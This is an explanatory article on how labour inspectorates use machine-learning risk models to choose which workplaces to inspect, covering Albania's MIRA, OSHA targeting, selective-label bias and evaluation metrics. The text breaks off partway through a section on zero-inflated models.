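# Using AI to enforce labour protections

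## What does labour inspection do, and where does AI enter it?

Labour inspectorates are public bodies that check whether employers obey the law on safety, pay, working hours and employment status. They can enter workplaces, question people, demand records and order changes. They usually have so few inspectors that most employers will not see one in a given year. Some inspectorates now use artificial intelligence to help this small staff do more. Much of it is machine learning software, which finds patterns in past inspections and uses them to predict what inspectors would find elsewhere. Inspectors also have to check the software that employers use to set shifts, track output and discipline staff.

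### What inspectors enforce, and with what powers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, sets the common framework for labour inspection. The main treaty is the ILO's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947), which 145 countries, not including the United States, had ratified by May 2016. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) list the subjects an inspectorate may cover: accidents and occupational disease, wages, hours and leave, harassment, child and forced labour, social security registration, and the employment relationship, including whether someone a firm treats as self-employed is legally its employee. National mandates differ. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers safety and health, while Albania's inspectorate also looks for undeclared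 work, which is paid work that is lawful in itself but hidden from the authorities.

These violations leave different traces. Anyone on a building site can see a missing guard rail, but only while it is missing. Evidence of underpayment can be found in payroll records, or in differences between those records and what the workers say. An undeclared worker is missing from a register. False self-employment may leave no trace in any single document, because it depends on who really decides how the work is done. Software can only analyse what somebody has recorded, so it is much better suited to some of these offences than others.

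Under the Convention, inspectors may enter any workplace liable to inspection at any hour of the day or night, without notice. They can interview people, examine documents and take samples. If they find a hazard, they can issue an improvement notice, which gives the employer a deadline to fix it. If the danger is imminent, they can issue a prohibition notice, which stops the work at once. Penalties are separate and can be imposed alongside a notice. Inspectors may also choose to warn or advise instead of prosecuting, and under the ILO guidelines they should distinguish an honest misunderstanding from "flagrant ill will".

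Because inspectors have that discretion, their files can show a fine for one workplace and advice for another with the same breach. A model trained on those files reflects the inspectors' habits as well as the employers' conduct.

Before visiting a firm, an inspector reads the agency's records on it, which cover earlier violations, accidents, confirmed complaints, the size of the workforce, and the chain of contractors. The visit leads to a written report, any notice or penalty, and a later check on whether the employer has put things right. The report goes into the firm's file, where it informs the next visit and, in an agency that uses machine learning, becomes training data.

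### Complaints, plans and too few inspectors

Inspectors make some visits in response to events, which OSHA calls "unprogrammed" inspections, and plan others in advance, which it calls "programmed". OSHA carried out 30,273 federal inspections in the 2025 fiscal year. Complaints, injuries, deaths and referrals prompted most of the 16,311 unprogrammed ones, and the other 13,962 came from programmes aimed at known hazards such as heat, silica dust and falls. In the 2024 fiscal year, OSHA made 7,509 inspections after complaints, 6,340 after referrals from other bodies, 863 after deaths or catastrophes, and 2,743 unprogrammed inspections of other kinds.

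The ILO guidelines warn that the most vulnerable workers are usually the ones who do not complain, and recommend that inspectorates balance reactive work with proactive work. Planned visits also protect the people who do complain. The Convention forbids inspectors to reveal to an employer that a complaint prompted a visit, but if every visit followed a complaint, the employer could infer it anyway.

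Agencies have the most freedom to choose workplaces when they plan inspections, so a model that ranks workplaces is most useful there. Planned inspections are also easier to cut than unplanned ones. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, OSHA's programmed, or planned, inspections fell by about 19%, while its unprogrammed ones fell by about 7%. One year proves little, but the pattern is what one would expect of an agency that is losing staff and must still inspect after a death.

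OSHA has been losing staff. The Labor Department's Inspector General, quoted in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*, reported 846 federal inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, for 11.6 million worksites. The 2026 report of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, gives a lower federal count of 618, plus 1,033 state inspectors, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The federation calculated that federal OSHA could visit each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*.

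Albania is a smaller and less extreme case. It had 117 inspectors for about 123,000 active businesses, or roughly 1,050 businesses per inspector, compared with some 7,000 workplaces per inspector in the United States. The inspectorate makes 10,000 to 12,000 inspections a year, depending on the source, which would cover 8 to 10% of businesses if none were inspected twice.

The ILO guidelines say that a ratio of inspectors to workers should not be used as a benchmark, because it doesn't account for how dangerous the work is or how complicated the law is. An accountancy office, for example, may never need a safety inspector. Still, the ratios show how much depends on which workplaces an agency selects. If it can visit only one in a hundred, that choice largely determines what it achieves, at least among the firms it visits.

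### Where software comes in

Labour inspectorates use AI at several stages between the initial desk work and the penalty. Some of the tools called AI do not learn from data, and the uses are easier to understand one at a time.

**Matching registers.** An inspectorate links its own files to those of the tax office, the social security fund and the company register, and looks for inconsistencies. For example, a restaurant with high turnover but only two part-time staff on its books is worth inspecting. Much of this is ordinary database work. Machine learning helps where the registers share no common number and software has to estimate whether two differently spelled entries are the same firm. Keith and Chawla (2026) write in *Data protection and the firewall*, a briefing for the migrants' rights network PICUM, that inspectorates increasingly rely on such linked data. They also note that a query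 to verify a work permit can set off immigration enforcement, even when the inspector only meant to check the employer.

A risk score is a number used to rank workplaces by a predicted outcome, such as the chance of a violation. Before machine learning, agencies relied on red-flag rules written by officials, such as inspecting any construction firm with a recent accident. Machine learning instead uses data from past inspections to determine which features were associated with violations and how much weight to give each. Albania's system uses features including a firm's size, location, industry, seasonal variation, working hours and compliance history.

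**Automated rule checks** compare records with a legal threshold and flag violations, such as a week that exceeds the maximum hours or an hourly rate below the minimum wage. A programmer writes the rule from the law, so the program needs no machine learning, although vendors and ministries may well call it AI. A timesheet falsified to show legal hours will pass the check. Spain has gone further and introduced automated penalties, which raise questions of evidence discussed later.

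**Classifying text.** Complaints, accident reports and job advertisements arrive as free text, and a classifier can sort them by subject or urgency so that an official reads the worst first. AI can therefore help with reactive work too, since an agency with more complaints than inspectors must rank them. Keith and Chawla describe labour authorities and civil society groups that watch social media for exploitative recruitment. They found that automated tools for collecting such material in bulk were not yet used systematically.

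**Analysing images.** Some inspectorates fly drones over large sites such as building works, fields and greenhouses to locate workers, view places that are dangerous to reach and plan an inspector's route on foot. Keith and Chawla describe this use as quite limited so far. The drones only provide footage, and AI is involved when software analyses it to detect, for example, a roof edge without a barrier.

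A mistake does more harm at some of these points than at others. If a risk score is wrong, an inspector loses an afternoon visiting a law-abiding employer, and a workplace that needed the visit doesn't get one. If an automated check is wrong and nobody reviews it, the employer may be fined for something that never happened. The ILO guidelines encourage inspectorates to explore algorithms for planning, "big data tools" and the forensic examination of electronic records. Under the guidelines, inspectorates that do so must take account of privacy and should tell employers' and workers' organisations about new tools in time for them to object.

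### Who uses what in 2026

Albania has the best-documented system in daily use. Its Matrix of Intelligence and Risk Assessment (MIRA), developed in a project with ILO support and European Union funding, combines a case-management database with a risk model. Ada Huibregtse's article for the ILO, *AI provides innovative ways to improve compliance with labour laws*, reports that MIRA runs nine machine-learning algorithms on historical inspection data, with more than 100 variables for each inspection. She says the inspectorate plans 70% of its inspections from MIRA's assessments and chooses the other 30% on other grounds, partly to collect fresh data and partly so that no business can assume it won't be inspected.

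The head of the inspectorate, Eljo Muçaj, gave a different split in a 2025 interview, reported in SCAN TV's *20% more foreign workers in Albania in 2025* (2025). He said 85% of inspections were planned by the system and 15% were "random, starting from complaints and accidents at work". The shares may have changed between the two accounts. Visits that follow complaints are not a random sample, because workplaces with complaints differ from those without, so the inspectorate cannot treat these visits as representative of Albanian business. Muçaj also mentioned about four complaints a day in 2024, or between 1,000 and 1,500 a year. That is close to 15% of 10,000 inspections, which leaves few that could have been chosen by lottery.

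In November 2025, the ILO (2025) cited MIRA to a United Nations commission as its example of AI used successfully. Nearly all public information about the system comes from the inspectorate that runs it or the organisation that backed it, which is a reason for caution about its results.

There is less evidence from other countries. Lithuania's inspectorate showed visiting officials its drones, QR-code identification and "AI-driven support technologies" in May 2025. The European Labour Authority, or ELA (2025), listed all of them among the inspectorate's operational practices, but it is less clear what the AI tools support, or how. Calebout's (2024) presentation on Belgium's plan against social fraud put data mining under risk management and treated electronic government as an important condition for it. The presentation is evidence of a strategy as of February 2024, but it contains little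 about which models Belgian inspectors use today.

In a wider survey, Keith and Chawla report that some European labour authorities are "testing or using" predictive analytics, drones, social media monitoring and web scraping. Their evidence has a similar limit, because the briefing came out in March 2026 but its interviews with officials in Finland, Czechia, Ireland, Spain and Belgium come from a 2023–2024 project. The technology has moved fast since then, so adoption has probably gone further than they found.

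Other examples are plans or do not involve AI, so counting them would overstate how much AI labour inspectorates use. In June 2026 Albanian officials took a three-day course in open-source intelligence, which means gathering evidence from public websites and social media. ESAP's *Albanian institutions strengthen Open-Source Intelligence capacities for smarter enforcement* (2026) records 18 participants, but training is not yet a deployed system. Australia's Fair Work Ombudsman uses complaints data and other information to find higher-risk cases, according to the ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026), but an agency can do this kind of risk-based targeting with a spreadsheet. For the United States, the researchers Johnson, Levine and Toffel argue that OSHA should adopt machine learning, and they estimate what it would gain.

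### What an inspection is supposed to change

Inspectors look for violations in order to improve compliance. Specific deterrence is when a firm complies better because an inspector has visited it. For example, a builder might put up guard rails after a fine and put them up again on the next site.

General deterrence is better compliance by firms that no inspector has visited but that fear a visit. It depends on how likely employers think an inspection is, which may be far from the actual likelihood. The ILO guidelines therefore suggest that agencies announce in advance which industries they will target, so that some firms correct violations before an inspector arrives. Because under 1% of workplaces are inspected, general deterrence could in principle improve compliance more than all on-site inspections do. It is also much harder to measure, according to the 2026 ILO paper, because many other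 things change employers' behaviour at the same time.

Algorithmic management is an employer's use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. This software can cause violations, for example when a scheduling program leaves no room for rest breaks. It also produces the time and pay records that inspectors examine.

Evidence on AI in labour inspection is scarce, and for some questions tax audits are the nearest substitute. Tax authorities face the same selection problem, with many taxpayers, few auditors, and records of past audits that can help predict which new ones will be worthwhile. Johnson, Levine and Toffel discuss worker safety and tax compliance together for this reason. Tax audits also produce a figure for what a firm owes, which researchers can compare with the model's prediction and with what auditors found when they chose the cases themselves.

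The comparison with tax also fails on this number, because unpaid tax can be collected years late, with interest, leaving the treasury more or less whole, while a crushed hand can't be undone. The value of a safety inspection lies in the injuries it prevents, which no file records. The workplace with the most violations is therefore not necessarily the best one to visit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel argue that OSHA should in theory inspect where a visit would reduce injuries the most, and a firm with a very bad record may pay the fine and change nothing.

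Wage enforcement is closer to tax enforcement, since back pay is also a sum of money. But an agency that tried to recover as much as possible would prioritise large employers who underpay thousands of people slightly over a farm that pays six people almost nothing. Evidence from tax is therefore quite informative about whether a model predicts what an auditor will find, but less so about whether the visit makes anybody better off.

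## How does a model choose which workplaces to inspect?

A targeting model ranks workplaces by priority, and the agency works down the list until it runs out of inspectors. Officials can also rank workplaces with hand-written rules. Either way, someone has to decide what kinds of workplaces should rank highest and which past cases to use as a guide, and those decisions can affect the list more than the choice of algorithm does.

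### From registers to a list of visits

The first step is to join registers so that each workplace has one row in a table, containing all the data public bodies hold on it. The table also needs the results of earlier inspections. *Data Mining for More Efficient Enforcement*, a toolkit for European inspectorates by De Wispelaere, Pacolet and colleagues, warns that these results may exist only on paper, in which case they must be digitised first.

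Some workplaces drop out at this stage. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, looked up about 22,000 entries from OSHA's target lists in a commercial database of American businesses and could not find about 2% of them. That is a good result, but the employers on those lists are fairly large. Stefanov, Mineva and Karaboev (2019), in *Toolkit on Risk Assessments for more efficient inspections*, remind inspectorates that a firm that never registered appears in no table. Such a firm gets no score, however badly it treats people.

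The agency then chooses an outcome for the model to predict. Each past case needs a label, which is the recorded value of that outcome, such as "violation found" or the number of injuries in the following year. These labels can be wrong. De Wispelaere and colleagues note that inspectors cannot always prove undeclared work where it exists, so a file may show no violation at a firm that broke the law. Files also contain mistakes. In September 2026 the Labor Department's Inspector General told OSHA that nearly 500 of its inspections of small, low-risk employers might have breached a limit in its budget law. OSHA looked at 27 of the files, and officials attributed 23 of them to coding errors, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

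Features are the facts from which the model predicts the outcome. Johnson and colleagues used about 25 kinds, including a workplace's size and working hours, its injury rates over the previous three years, the average injury rate and average penalties in its industry, whether OSHA had inspected it before, the age of the business, and a credit score. Where a value was missing, they filled in the average. They used only figures from before the year of the inspection, a rule that is easy to break by accident. A model that relies on something officials record only during a visit, such as the number of workers they interviewed, will seem accurate on old cases but be useless on new ones, because that information doesn't exist yet.

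In training, an algorithm searches past cases for combinations of features associated with the outcome. A decision tree, one of the simplest methods, repeatedly splits workplaces in two, for example by whether they have more than fifty staff and then by whether they are in construction, until the workplaces in each final group are similar. The analyst holds back some past cases to check the predictions, because a flexible model can reproduce almost any data used to fit it. Johnson and colleagues repeated this 250 times, holding back a different random half each time.

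The finished model uses the features of each current workplace to give it a risk score, and software sorts the scores. Latvia gives taxpayers risk points. According to Stefanov and colleagues, Lithuania's labour inspectorate divides cases into a green zone to ignore, a yellow zone to monitor and a red zone to check. They add that the inspectorate, not the software, should decide whether to visit.

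An agency that can make 500 visits inspects the 500 workplaces with the highest scores and leaves out the 501st, though its score may be almost the same. OSHA instead selects workplaces at random in its main programme of planned inspections outside construction. Under its directive on *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), software draws a batch of 5 to 50 workplaces from a local office's list. The office sets the size of the batch to suit its resources and must open an inspection at every workplace in it before starting on the next, so inspectors can't skip the difficult ones. Johnson, Levine and Toffel's study used data from an earlier version of this lottery.

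### Rules written by hand

OSHA's list comes from a red-flag rule. For each workplace, the agency calculates how many injuries per 100 full-time workers led to days off work, restricted duties or a transfer. A workplace goes on the list if its 2023 rate was above a threshold, which is different for manufacturing than for everything else. It is also listed if its rate was at least twice the national average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023.

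European rules for detecting undeclared work tend to use more flags. Stefanov and colleagues give examples such as a workforce that is 25 to 50% part-time, staff turnover above 10% a month, or many companies at the same address. Officials give each flag a weight, and software adds up the weights of each firm's flags to produce a ranked list that looks just like a machine-learning model's.

A rule needs no training data, so it suits a new agency or a new kind of fraud. An inspector can also see which flag led to the inspection, and so what to look for. But somebody has to think of every exception. For instance, people under 25 often work part-time, so the part-time flag should count for less in a business full of students. An algorithm trained on enough past cases could find that exception on its own, along with others nobody would have thought of, but it will pick up coincidences in the data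 just as readily.

Agencies can use both. By 2017, Belgium's social security service was using machine learning, a search for anomalies, and network analysis, which looks for links between companies, such as a shared accountant or director. De Wispelaere and colleagues report that its inspectors suggested what to look for and checked the results.

### Violations, harm, or harm averted

"Risk" is an imprecise term for what a targeting model predicts. *Risk-based regulation for all* (Ribas and Bermudez, 2022), a study of Brazil's telecommunications regulator, explains that risk-based regulation considers both the probability of a breach and its consequences. An analyst has to train the model on a more definite target, and there are three plausible ones.

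The simplest thing for a model to predict is the probability of a violation. Inspectors look for violations, so their records contain many examples. But unless the agency weights violations by seriousness, a missing form counts as much as a missing guard rail.

An agency can instead predict harm. Let Y(0) be the number of serious injuries a workplace would have over, say, the next five years if no inspector came, and Y(1) the number if one did. Ranking by Y(0) puts the most dangerous workplaces first.

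Ranking workplaces by Y(0) − Y(1), the treatment effect of an inspection, prioritises those where a visit would prevent the most injuries.

Suppose an agency has one visit left and three candidates, with these invented figures:

| Workplace | Chance of a violation | Injuries without a visit, Y(0) | Injuries with a visit, Y(1) | Injuries averted, Y(0) − Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (paperwork) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
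| B | 50% | 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 40% | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

If the model predicts violations, the inspector goes to A, where the paperwork is almost certainly wrong and hardly anybody gets hurt. If it predicts harm, she goes to B. If it predicts how much harm a visit would avert, she goes to C, where the visit prevents four times as many injuries as at B and twelve times as many as at A, even though C is the least likely of the three to be breaking the law. B might be a warehouse where people get hurt because they work at a pace that no rule forbids, and C might be a workshop whose owner never learned that his presses need guards.

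The choice of C is debatable, because B's workers are in the most danger and visiting only responsive employers would reward a stubborn one with fewer inspections. One answer is that B needs something other than a routine visit, such as prosecution or repeated checks, and that the agency should estimate the effect of that instead. Another is that a labour inspectorate has some duty to the people at greatest risk even when it can do little for them, though an algorithm can't settle whether it does.

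Averted harm is also by far the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same workplace over the same period. The files show injuries without a visit at uninspected workplaces and injuries after a visit at inspected ones. Comparing the two groups directly can be badly misleading. If inspectors visit dangerous sites and cut average injuries there from 10 to 9, while the safer sites they skip average 3, comparing 9 with 3 would make it look as if each inspection caused six injuries.

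Statisticians can adjust only for differences recorded in the data, and inspectors often act on information that isn't recorded. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which makes the case for a randomised trial, warns that the usual adjustments can therefore produce "highly inaccurate results".

A lottery removes the problem because the workplaces selected for a visit and those not selected are alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Any later difference in injuries beyond what chance would produce is then the effect of the visits. To find out where the effect is largest, Johnson and colleagues used a causal forest, an algorithm that groups workplaces by their features, compares those selected with those not selected within each group, and averages the results over many different groupings. Without a lottery, researchers can sometimes compare workplaces just above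 and just below an arbitrary cut-off, where luck largely determines which side a workplace falls on, but this works only for workplaces near the cut-off.

Even when a lottery decides which workplaces are inspected, nobody can check the estimated effect of inspecting a particular one. Johnson and colleagues could test their predictions of Y(0) against the injuries that uninspected workplaces went on to report, and the predictions accounted for about 68% of the variation, but they had no such test for the treatment effect. An agency with few randomised visits may therefore do better to rank workplaces by expected harm, which it can predict fairly well, than by a noisy estimate of how much harm an inspection would prevent.

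### Learning where inspectors used to look

Models that predict violations have a different gap in their data, known as the selective labels problem. An agency finds out whether a workplace was breaking the law only if somebody inspected it, and inspectors rarely choose workplaces at random.

In a hypothetical city, two districts have equal numbers of restaurants, and 30% of the restaurants in each break the law. Inspectors have made 90 visits in the north and 10 in the south, so they have recorded 27 violations in the north and 3 in the south. If an analyst treats every uninspected restaurant as compliant, the resulting model will rate the north nine times as risky as the south. Excluding the uninspected restaurants gives 30% for both districts, though the southern figure rests on three violations. But excluding them does not help if the southern visits all followed complaints and so, as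 in Albania, were not a random sample.

The problem can then reinforce itself, because the agency sends inspectors where the scores are high, and those visits supply the labels for the next round of training. With the carelessly built model, inspectors would make nearly all their visits in the north and find plenty of violations, which would seem to confirm that the model was right.

Greece has had a cycle like this since 2018, using red-flag rules instead of a trained model. Officials set the rules, rank companies, inspect some of them, enter the results and revise the rules. The European Labour Authority's *Risk Analysis Tool of the Greek Labour Inspectorate* gives the example of ten flagged companies, five of which turn out to have undeclared workers. The other five inspections help officials correct rules that wrongly flag companies, but none of the ten shows whether unflagged companies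 have undeclared workers. As officials remove false alarms, the share of inspections that find violations can rise for years while the system keeps missing the same offenders.

This matters more when the system chooses a larger share of the visits. The Greek inspectorate aimed to base only 10% of its inspections on the tool in late 2018, so most of its new results came from visits chosen in other ways. Albania's model plans most inspections, so the risk is much greater there.

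A firm's record is a particularly awkward feature because it partly measures where inspectors have been. Stefanov and colleagues report that Belgium's system ranks companies with past undeclared work as more likely to offend again. That seems reasonable, but a company has such a record only if somebody once caught it.

Complaints identify some firms that a model would miss, and they can be very reliable. Stefanov and colleagues report that inspections after a tip-off in Cyprus found undeclared work 99% of the time. They also describe "complaint silent" industries and regions, where workers don't complain even though they may have good reason to. Because of these industries and regions, Britain's tax authority divided its work equally between complaints and risk assessment. Neither method would reveal much about a firm that looks ordinary on paper and whose workers don't complain.

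### What random visits cost

An agency can find such firms by reserving some visits for workplaces chosen at random. Every workplace on the register needs some chance of selection, and the agency has to know that chance, but it can differ between workplaces. If inspectors visit one in every 200 low-scoring workplaces, each violation they find there represents roughly 200 in the whole group, and the analyst can weight it accordingly when retraining the model.

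De Wispelaere and colleagues recommend keeping random audits for related reasons. Random audits can reveal new kinds of fraud, and they provide a benchmark, since a model is useless if it finds no more than random selection does. If the agency also keeps tracking the workplaces that were not randomly selected, it can compare the two groups to estimate how many injuries an inspection prevents.

Choosing some visits by lottery means that inspectors miss violations they would have found elsewhere. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 visits a year and finds violations on 50% of those its model selects, while 20% of all workplaces are in violation. If it chooses 100 of the visits by lottery instead, it finds about 20 violations on them rather than 50, and so loses 30 of the 500 it would have found, or 6%. The true loss is probably smaller, because the lottery replaces visits at the bottom of the model's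 list, which are the least likely to find violations.

If 100 random visits find 20 violations, the agency can estimate that the base rate is about 20%, give or take 8 percentage points. That is enough to show that the model beats chance, but 20 violations are far too few to train a new model on. For an offence found at one workplace in fifty, 100 random visits would find only about two cases. The agency would have to pool several years of results, or sample more heavily from the kinds of workplace it knows least about.

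When an agency inspects some workplaces at random, law-abiding employers lose part of a day, and workers at a dangerous site that narrowly missed selection go without a visit. Ribas and Bermudez cite a consensus among regulators that random inspection is a poor option. That is true of random inspection as the main way to choose workplaces, but it doesn't rule out reserving a small share of visits for random selection so that the agency can check the rest of its work.

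### Injury rates as a label

Selective labels would matter much less if every workplace reported its outcomes, whether or not an inspector came. Injury records come close to this, but employers write them, so they may be inaccurate.

Adam Finkel, a former head of health standards at OSHA, argued in *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) that choosing workplaces by injury rate led OSHA to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms with high rates that were obeying every rule. It also missed firms whose rates were low because they reported inaccurately or because their hazards had not hurt anyone yet. This approach favours firms that discourage reporting over those that record every injury. A model trained on these figures would have the same fault, even if it became better at predicting recorded injuries.

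Some employers appear to leave injuries out of their records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some companies pressed workers not to report injuries, according to Claims Journal (2009). Some health providers said companies had pressed them to withhold treatment so that there would be nothing to report. Occupational Health & Safety reports that from 2016 to 2020, an average of 59% of establishments required to file yearly injury reports with OSHA failed to do so, and that OSHA could not tell whether a given establishment had to file.

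Johnson, Levine and Toffel, whose study relies on employers' injury reports, defend their reliability. They cite a comparison with workers' compensation claims in Minnesota, which found discrepancies but no systematic under-reporting, and OSHA audits, which found few false returns. However, the audits only checked employers' reports against their own injury logs, so they could not catch injuries that were never logged. Employers also report amputations quite accurately, but chronic conditions such as carpal tunnel syndrome much less so. The researchers therefore counted only injuries serious enough to cause days off work, a sensible choice for anyone training a model on these data.

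An inspection can change how an employer reports injuries as well as how many occur, which remains a problem for studies of averted harm. An employer fined for bad records may start recording every injury, which would make the inspection look harmful. Another may hide injuries to avoid a second inspection, which would make the first look successful.

Honestly reported injury rates can also mislead. In a workplace with 20 full-time staff, a single injury gives a rate of 5 per 100, more than double the American private-sector average of 2.3 in the 2000s. The figures are also old by the time inspectors use them. Under OSHA's current directive, which runs until May 2027 unless the agency replaces it, OSHA uses 2023 data to select workplaces with high rates. Johnson, Levine and Toffel wrote in The Regulatory Review in 2024 that a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is among the most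 hazardous today.

OSHA guards against some of this by adding two random samples to its list. One is of workplaces that reported low rates, so that inspectors can check whether the figures are true. The other is of workplaces that sent no data, so that employers can't escape inspection simply by failing to report.

Finkel and his colleagues looked beyond injury rates by linking OSHA's inspections from 2008 and 2009 to other agencies' records. They found that conditions, measured by OSHA's penalties, were on average more than five times as severe at sites that persistently broke environmental rules as at sites the environmental agency had never inspected. Persistent environmental violations are therefore a promising feature for a model, though large plants may attract more attention and bigger fines from both agencies. The comparison also covers only workplaces that OSHA chose to inspect,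 so it has its own selective-labels problem.

His team planned to test its model on fatal accidents from 2010 to 2012. Deaths make a good check because they usually come to light whether or not an inspector has ever visited. But they are too rare to serve as the main label. By Finkel's figures, workplace accidents caused about one death a year for every 1,800 establishments.

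## How accurately do the models find violations?

Researchers test a targeting model on past inspections held back from its training, comparing its predictions with what inspectors recorded. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right. Precision is the share of flagged workplaces that had violations, so inspectors can use it to estimate how often a recommended visit will find one. Recall is the share of all violating workplaces that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of compliant workplaces that it left unflagged.

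A model can do well on one of these measures and still be useless. Much depends on the base rate, the share of workplaces with violations in the group the model is applied to. All the measures also describe only workplaces that somebody chose to inspect, a problem known as selective labels.

### The Albanian test

Before Albania began using MIRA, Ada Huibregtse and Eleni Alogogianni (2023) tested machine learning on 12,660 Albanian labour inspections from 2021 and 2022. They described each inspection by eight attributes and used associative classification, which learns if-then rules. An invented example is "if the business is a bar, has fewer than five registered staff and opens at night, expect undeclared work".

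The algorithm looks for combinations of attributes that often occur together with a particular result. It keeps a rule only if enough past inspections fit it (the rule's support) and a large enough share of the inspections that meet its conditions had the predicted result (its confidence). In a common version of the method, the software sorts the rules, mainly by confidence, and uses the first one that fits a new workplace. An inspector can then read the rule that led to the visit.

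For undeclared work, the model had an accuracy of 70.64%, a precision of 63.63%, a recall of 58.7% and a specificity of 78.35%. The headline comparison of the model's accuracy with a base rate of 39.21% is misleading, because it suggests the model nearly doubled the inspectorate's success. The base rate is how often an inspector would find undeclared work by picking test cases at random, while accuracy also counts correct predictions that there was nothing to find. A program that never predicted undeclared work would find none, yet its accuracy would be 60.79%.

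Undeclared work was found at 63.63% of the workplaces the model flagged (its precision), compared with 39.21% of all workplaces in the test data (the base rate). Following the model would therefore have made a visit about 1.6 times as likely to find undeclared work. That is a useful gain, though the model also missed about four in ten of the workplaces with undeclared workers.

In her later article on MIRA, Huibregtse reports a "30 per cent improvement" over the old red-flag methods but doesn't show how she calculated it. The gap between 70.64% and 39.21% is 31 percentage points, so her figure may come from the same comparison. If so, it doesn't measure how well the red-flag rules would have done on the same workplaces.

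### The same model at a realistic base rate

The base rate of 39.21% is much higher than an inspector would meet in practice, since 8.35% of all inspections found undeclared work. The test data left out firms where inspectors had found only other violations, so the model had to distinguish firms with undeclared workers only from those with no violations at all.

The effect on precision follows from a short formula:

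precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Among 10,000 workplaces with the lower base rate, 835 would have undeclared work. With a recall of 58.7%, the model would flag 490 of them. It would also wrongly flag 21.65% of the other 9,165, or 1,984. Inspectors would therefore find undeclared work on 490 of the 2,474 recommended visits, or about 20%.

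| Measure | Test data | All inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 39.21% | 8.35% |
| Recall | 58.7% | 58.7% (assumed) |
| Specificity | 78.35% | 78.35% (assumed) |
| Precision | 63.63% | about 20% |
| Accuracy | 70.64% | about 77% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 60.79% | 91.65% |

Four out of five recommended visits would therefore find no undeclared worker. The model would still be useful, because only about 8% of randomly chosen visits would find one. Its accuracy would rise to 77% even though its precision would fall by two-thirds, but the program that always answers "no" would be about 92% accurate.

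The 20% precision estimate depends on false alarms being as common among the omitted firms as among the clean ones. This matters a lot because, if the test data included every case of undeclared work, the two base rates imply that the omitted inspections made up nearly four-fifths of the total. Firms that break other labour laws probably look more like firms with undeclared workers than clean firms do. Precision would be about 13% if the model flagged 40% of these omitted firms, and about 31% if it flagged only 10%.

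Many of these false alarms would still lead to useful visits, however, because the omitted firms were all breaking some other rule. An inspector who found no undeclared worker there might well find a missing contract or an unguarded machine. How much a false alarm matters depends on whether the agency wants to find undeclared work in particular or any violation.

### Undeclared work in Greece

The Albanian test followed earlier work in Greece. Alogogianni's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable machine learning for undeclared work prediction* (2024), brought together 96 models for the Greek inspectorate, all using associative classification.

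One of the Greek experiments used 16,718 inspections made in 2018 and 2019 in Attica, the region around Athens. The researchers used 12 features, including a firm's industry, size, average pay, inspection record, and how often it had changed its staff's declared schedules in the previous six months. They too left out inspections that had found violations but no undeclared work. Even then, only 5.29% of the remaining cases involved undeclared work.

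So few cases involved undeclared work that accuracy was almost meaningless. One model was right 94.78% of the time, barely above the 94.71% it would have scored by always answering "no", and it found only 4.36% of the cases of undeclared work.

An algorithm trained on such lopsided data can learn to predict "no" almost every time, because that is nearly always correct. To prevent this, the researchers randomly deleted compliant firms from the training data until there were as many non-compliant firms as compliant ones. They left the test data unchanged. The best model trained this way found 70.45% of the undeclared work by flagging 32.48% of all the inspections. Its precision was 11.46%, about twice the base rate. Putting the omitted inspections back, on the same assumption as in the Albanian example, lowers its precision to about 7%.

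A different algorithm, trained on the original imbalanced data, flagged only 13.35% of the inspections. It found about 41% of the undeclared work, with a precision of just over 16%. The researchers preferred the first model because they considered a missed violation much worse than a wasted visit and ranked the models by a score that treated recall as five times as important as precision.

That preference makes sense if the inspectorate can visit every workplace the model flags. But the Greek inspectorate had about 35,000 visits for undeclared and underdeclared work, and the country had some 340,000 companies. If the first model flagged a third of them, as it did in the test, inspectors could visit less than a third of the roughly 110,000 companies on the list, and each visit that found no violation would mean a missed violation somewhere else. An agency in that position needs high precision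 among the few workplaces it can visit, so the second model would probably serve it better.

High recall can also be misleading when violations are common. The researchers built another model to find undeclared or underdeclared work, in which the employer registers a job but understates the hours or pay. It found 80.05% of the cases. Its precision was 46.81%, and 38.25% of all the inspections involved such work, so it must have flagged about 65% of them. Picking 65% of the inspections at random would have found about 65% of the cases, so the model improved on random selection by about 15 percentage points.

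All these results come from dividing the inspections into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. The training and test cases came from the same region and the same two years, so the results don't show how well the models would have worked a year later.

### When a zero may mean that nobody looked

In the Greek and Albanian tests, firms with a clean inspection result were assumed to be complying. Jafari, De Azevedo Drummond and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing detection of labor violations in the agricultural sector*, could not make that assumption with American records on the H-2A visa, which lets farms hire seasonal workers from abroad and generally ties each worker to the employer who applied. They examined 11,976 federal investigations of agricultural employers from 2010 to 2020. Only 2,523 of them, or 21%, recorded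 any H-2A violations, but those cases had 73,781 violations in total, an average of 29 each.

The other 79% recorded zero. Investigators may have checked the visa rules and found nothing wrong, or missed violations. They may have been looking into something else, or the farm may not have employed anyone on an H-2A visa.

Jafari and colleagues dealt with this by using a zero-inflated model. Let Φ be the probability that a case could not have produced a recorded H-2A violation, because nobody was looking for one or because the farm had no such workers. For the remaining cases, let g(y) be the probability of finding y violations. Then:

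P(0) = Φ + (1 − Φ) × g(0)

P(y) = (1 − Φ) × g(y), for y = 1, 2, 3 and so on

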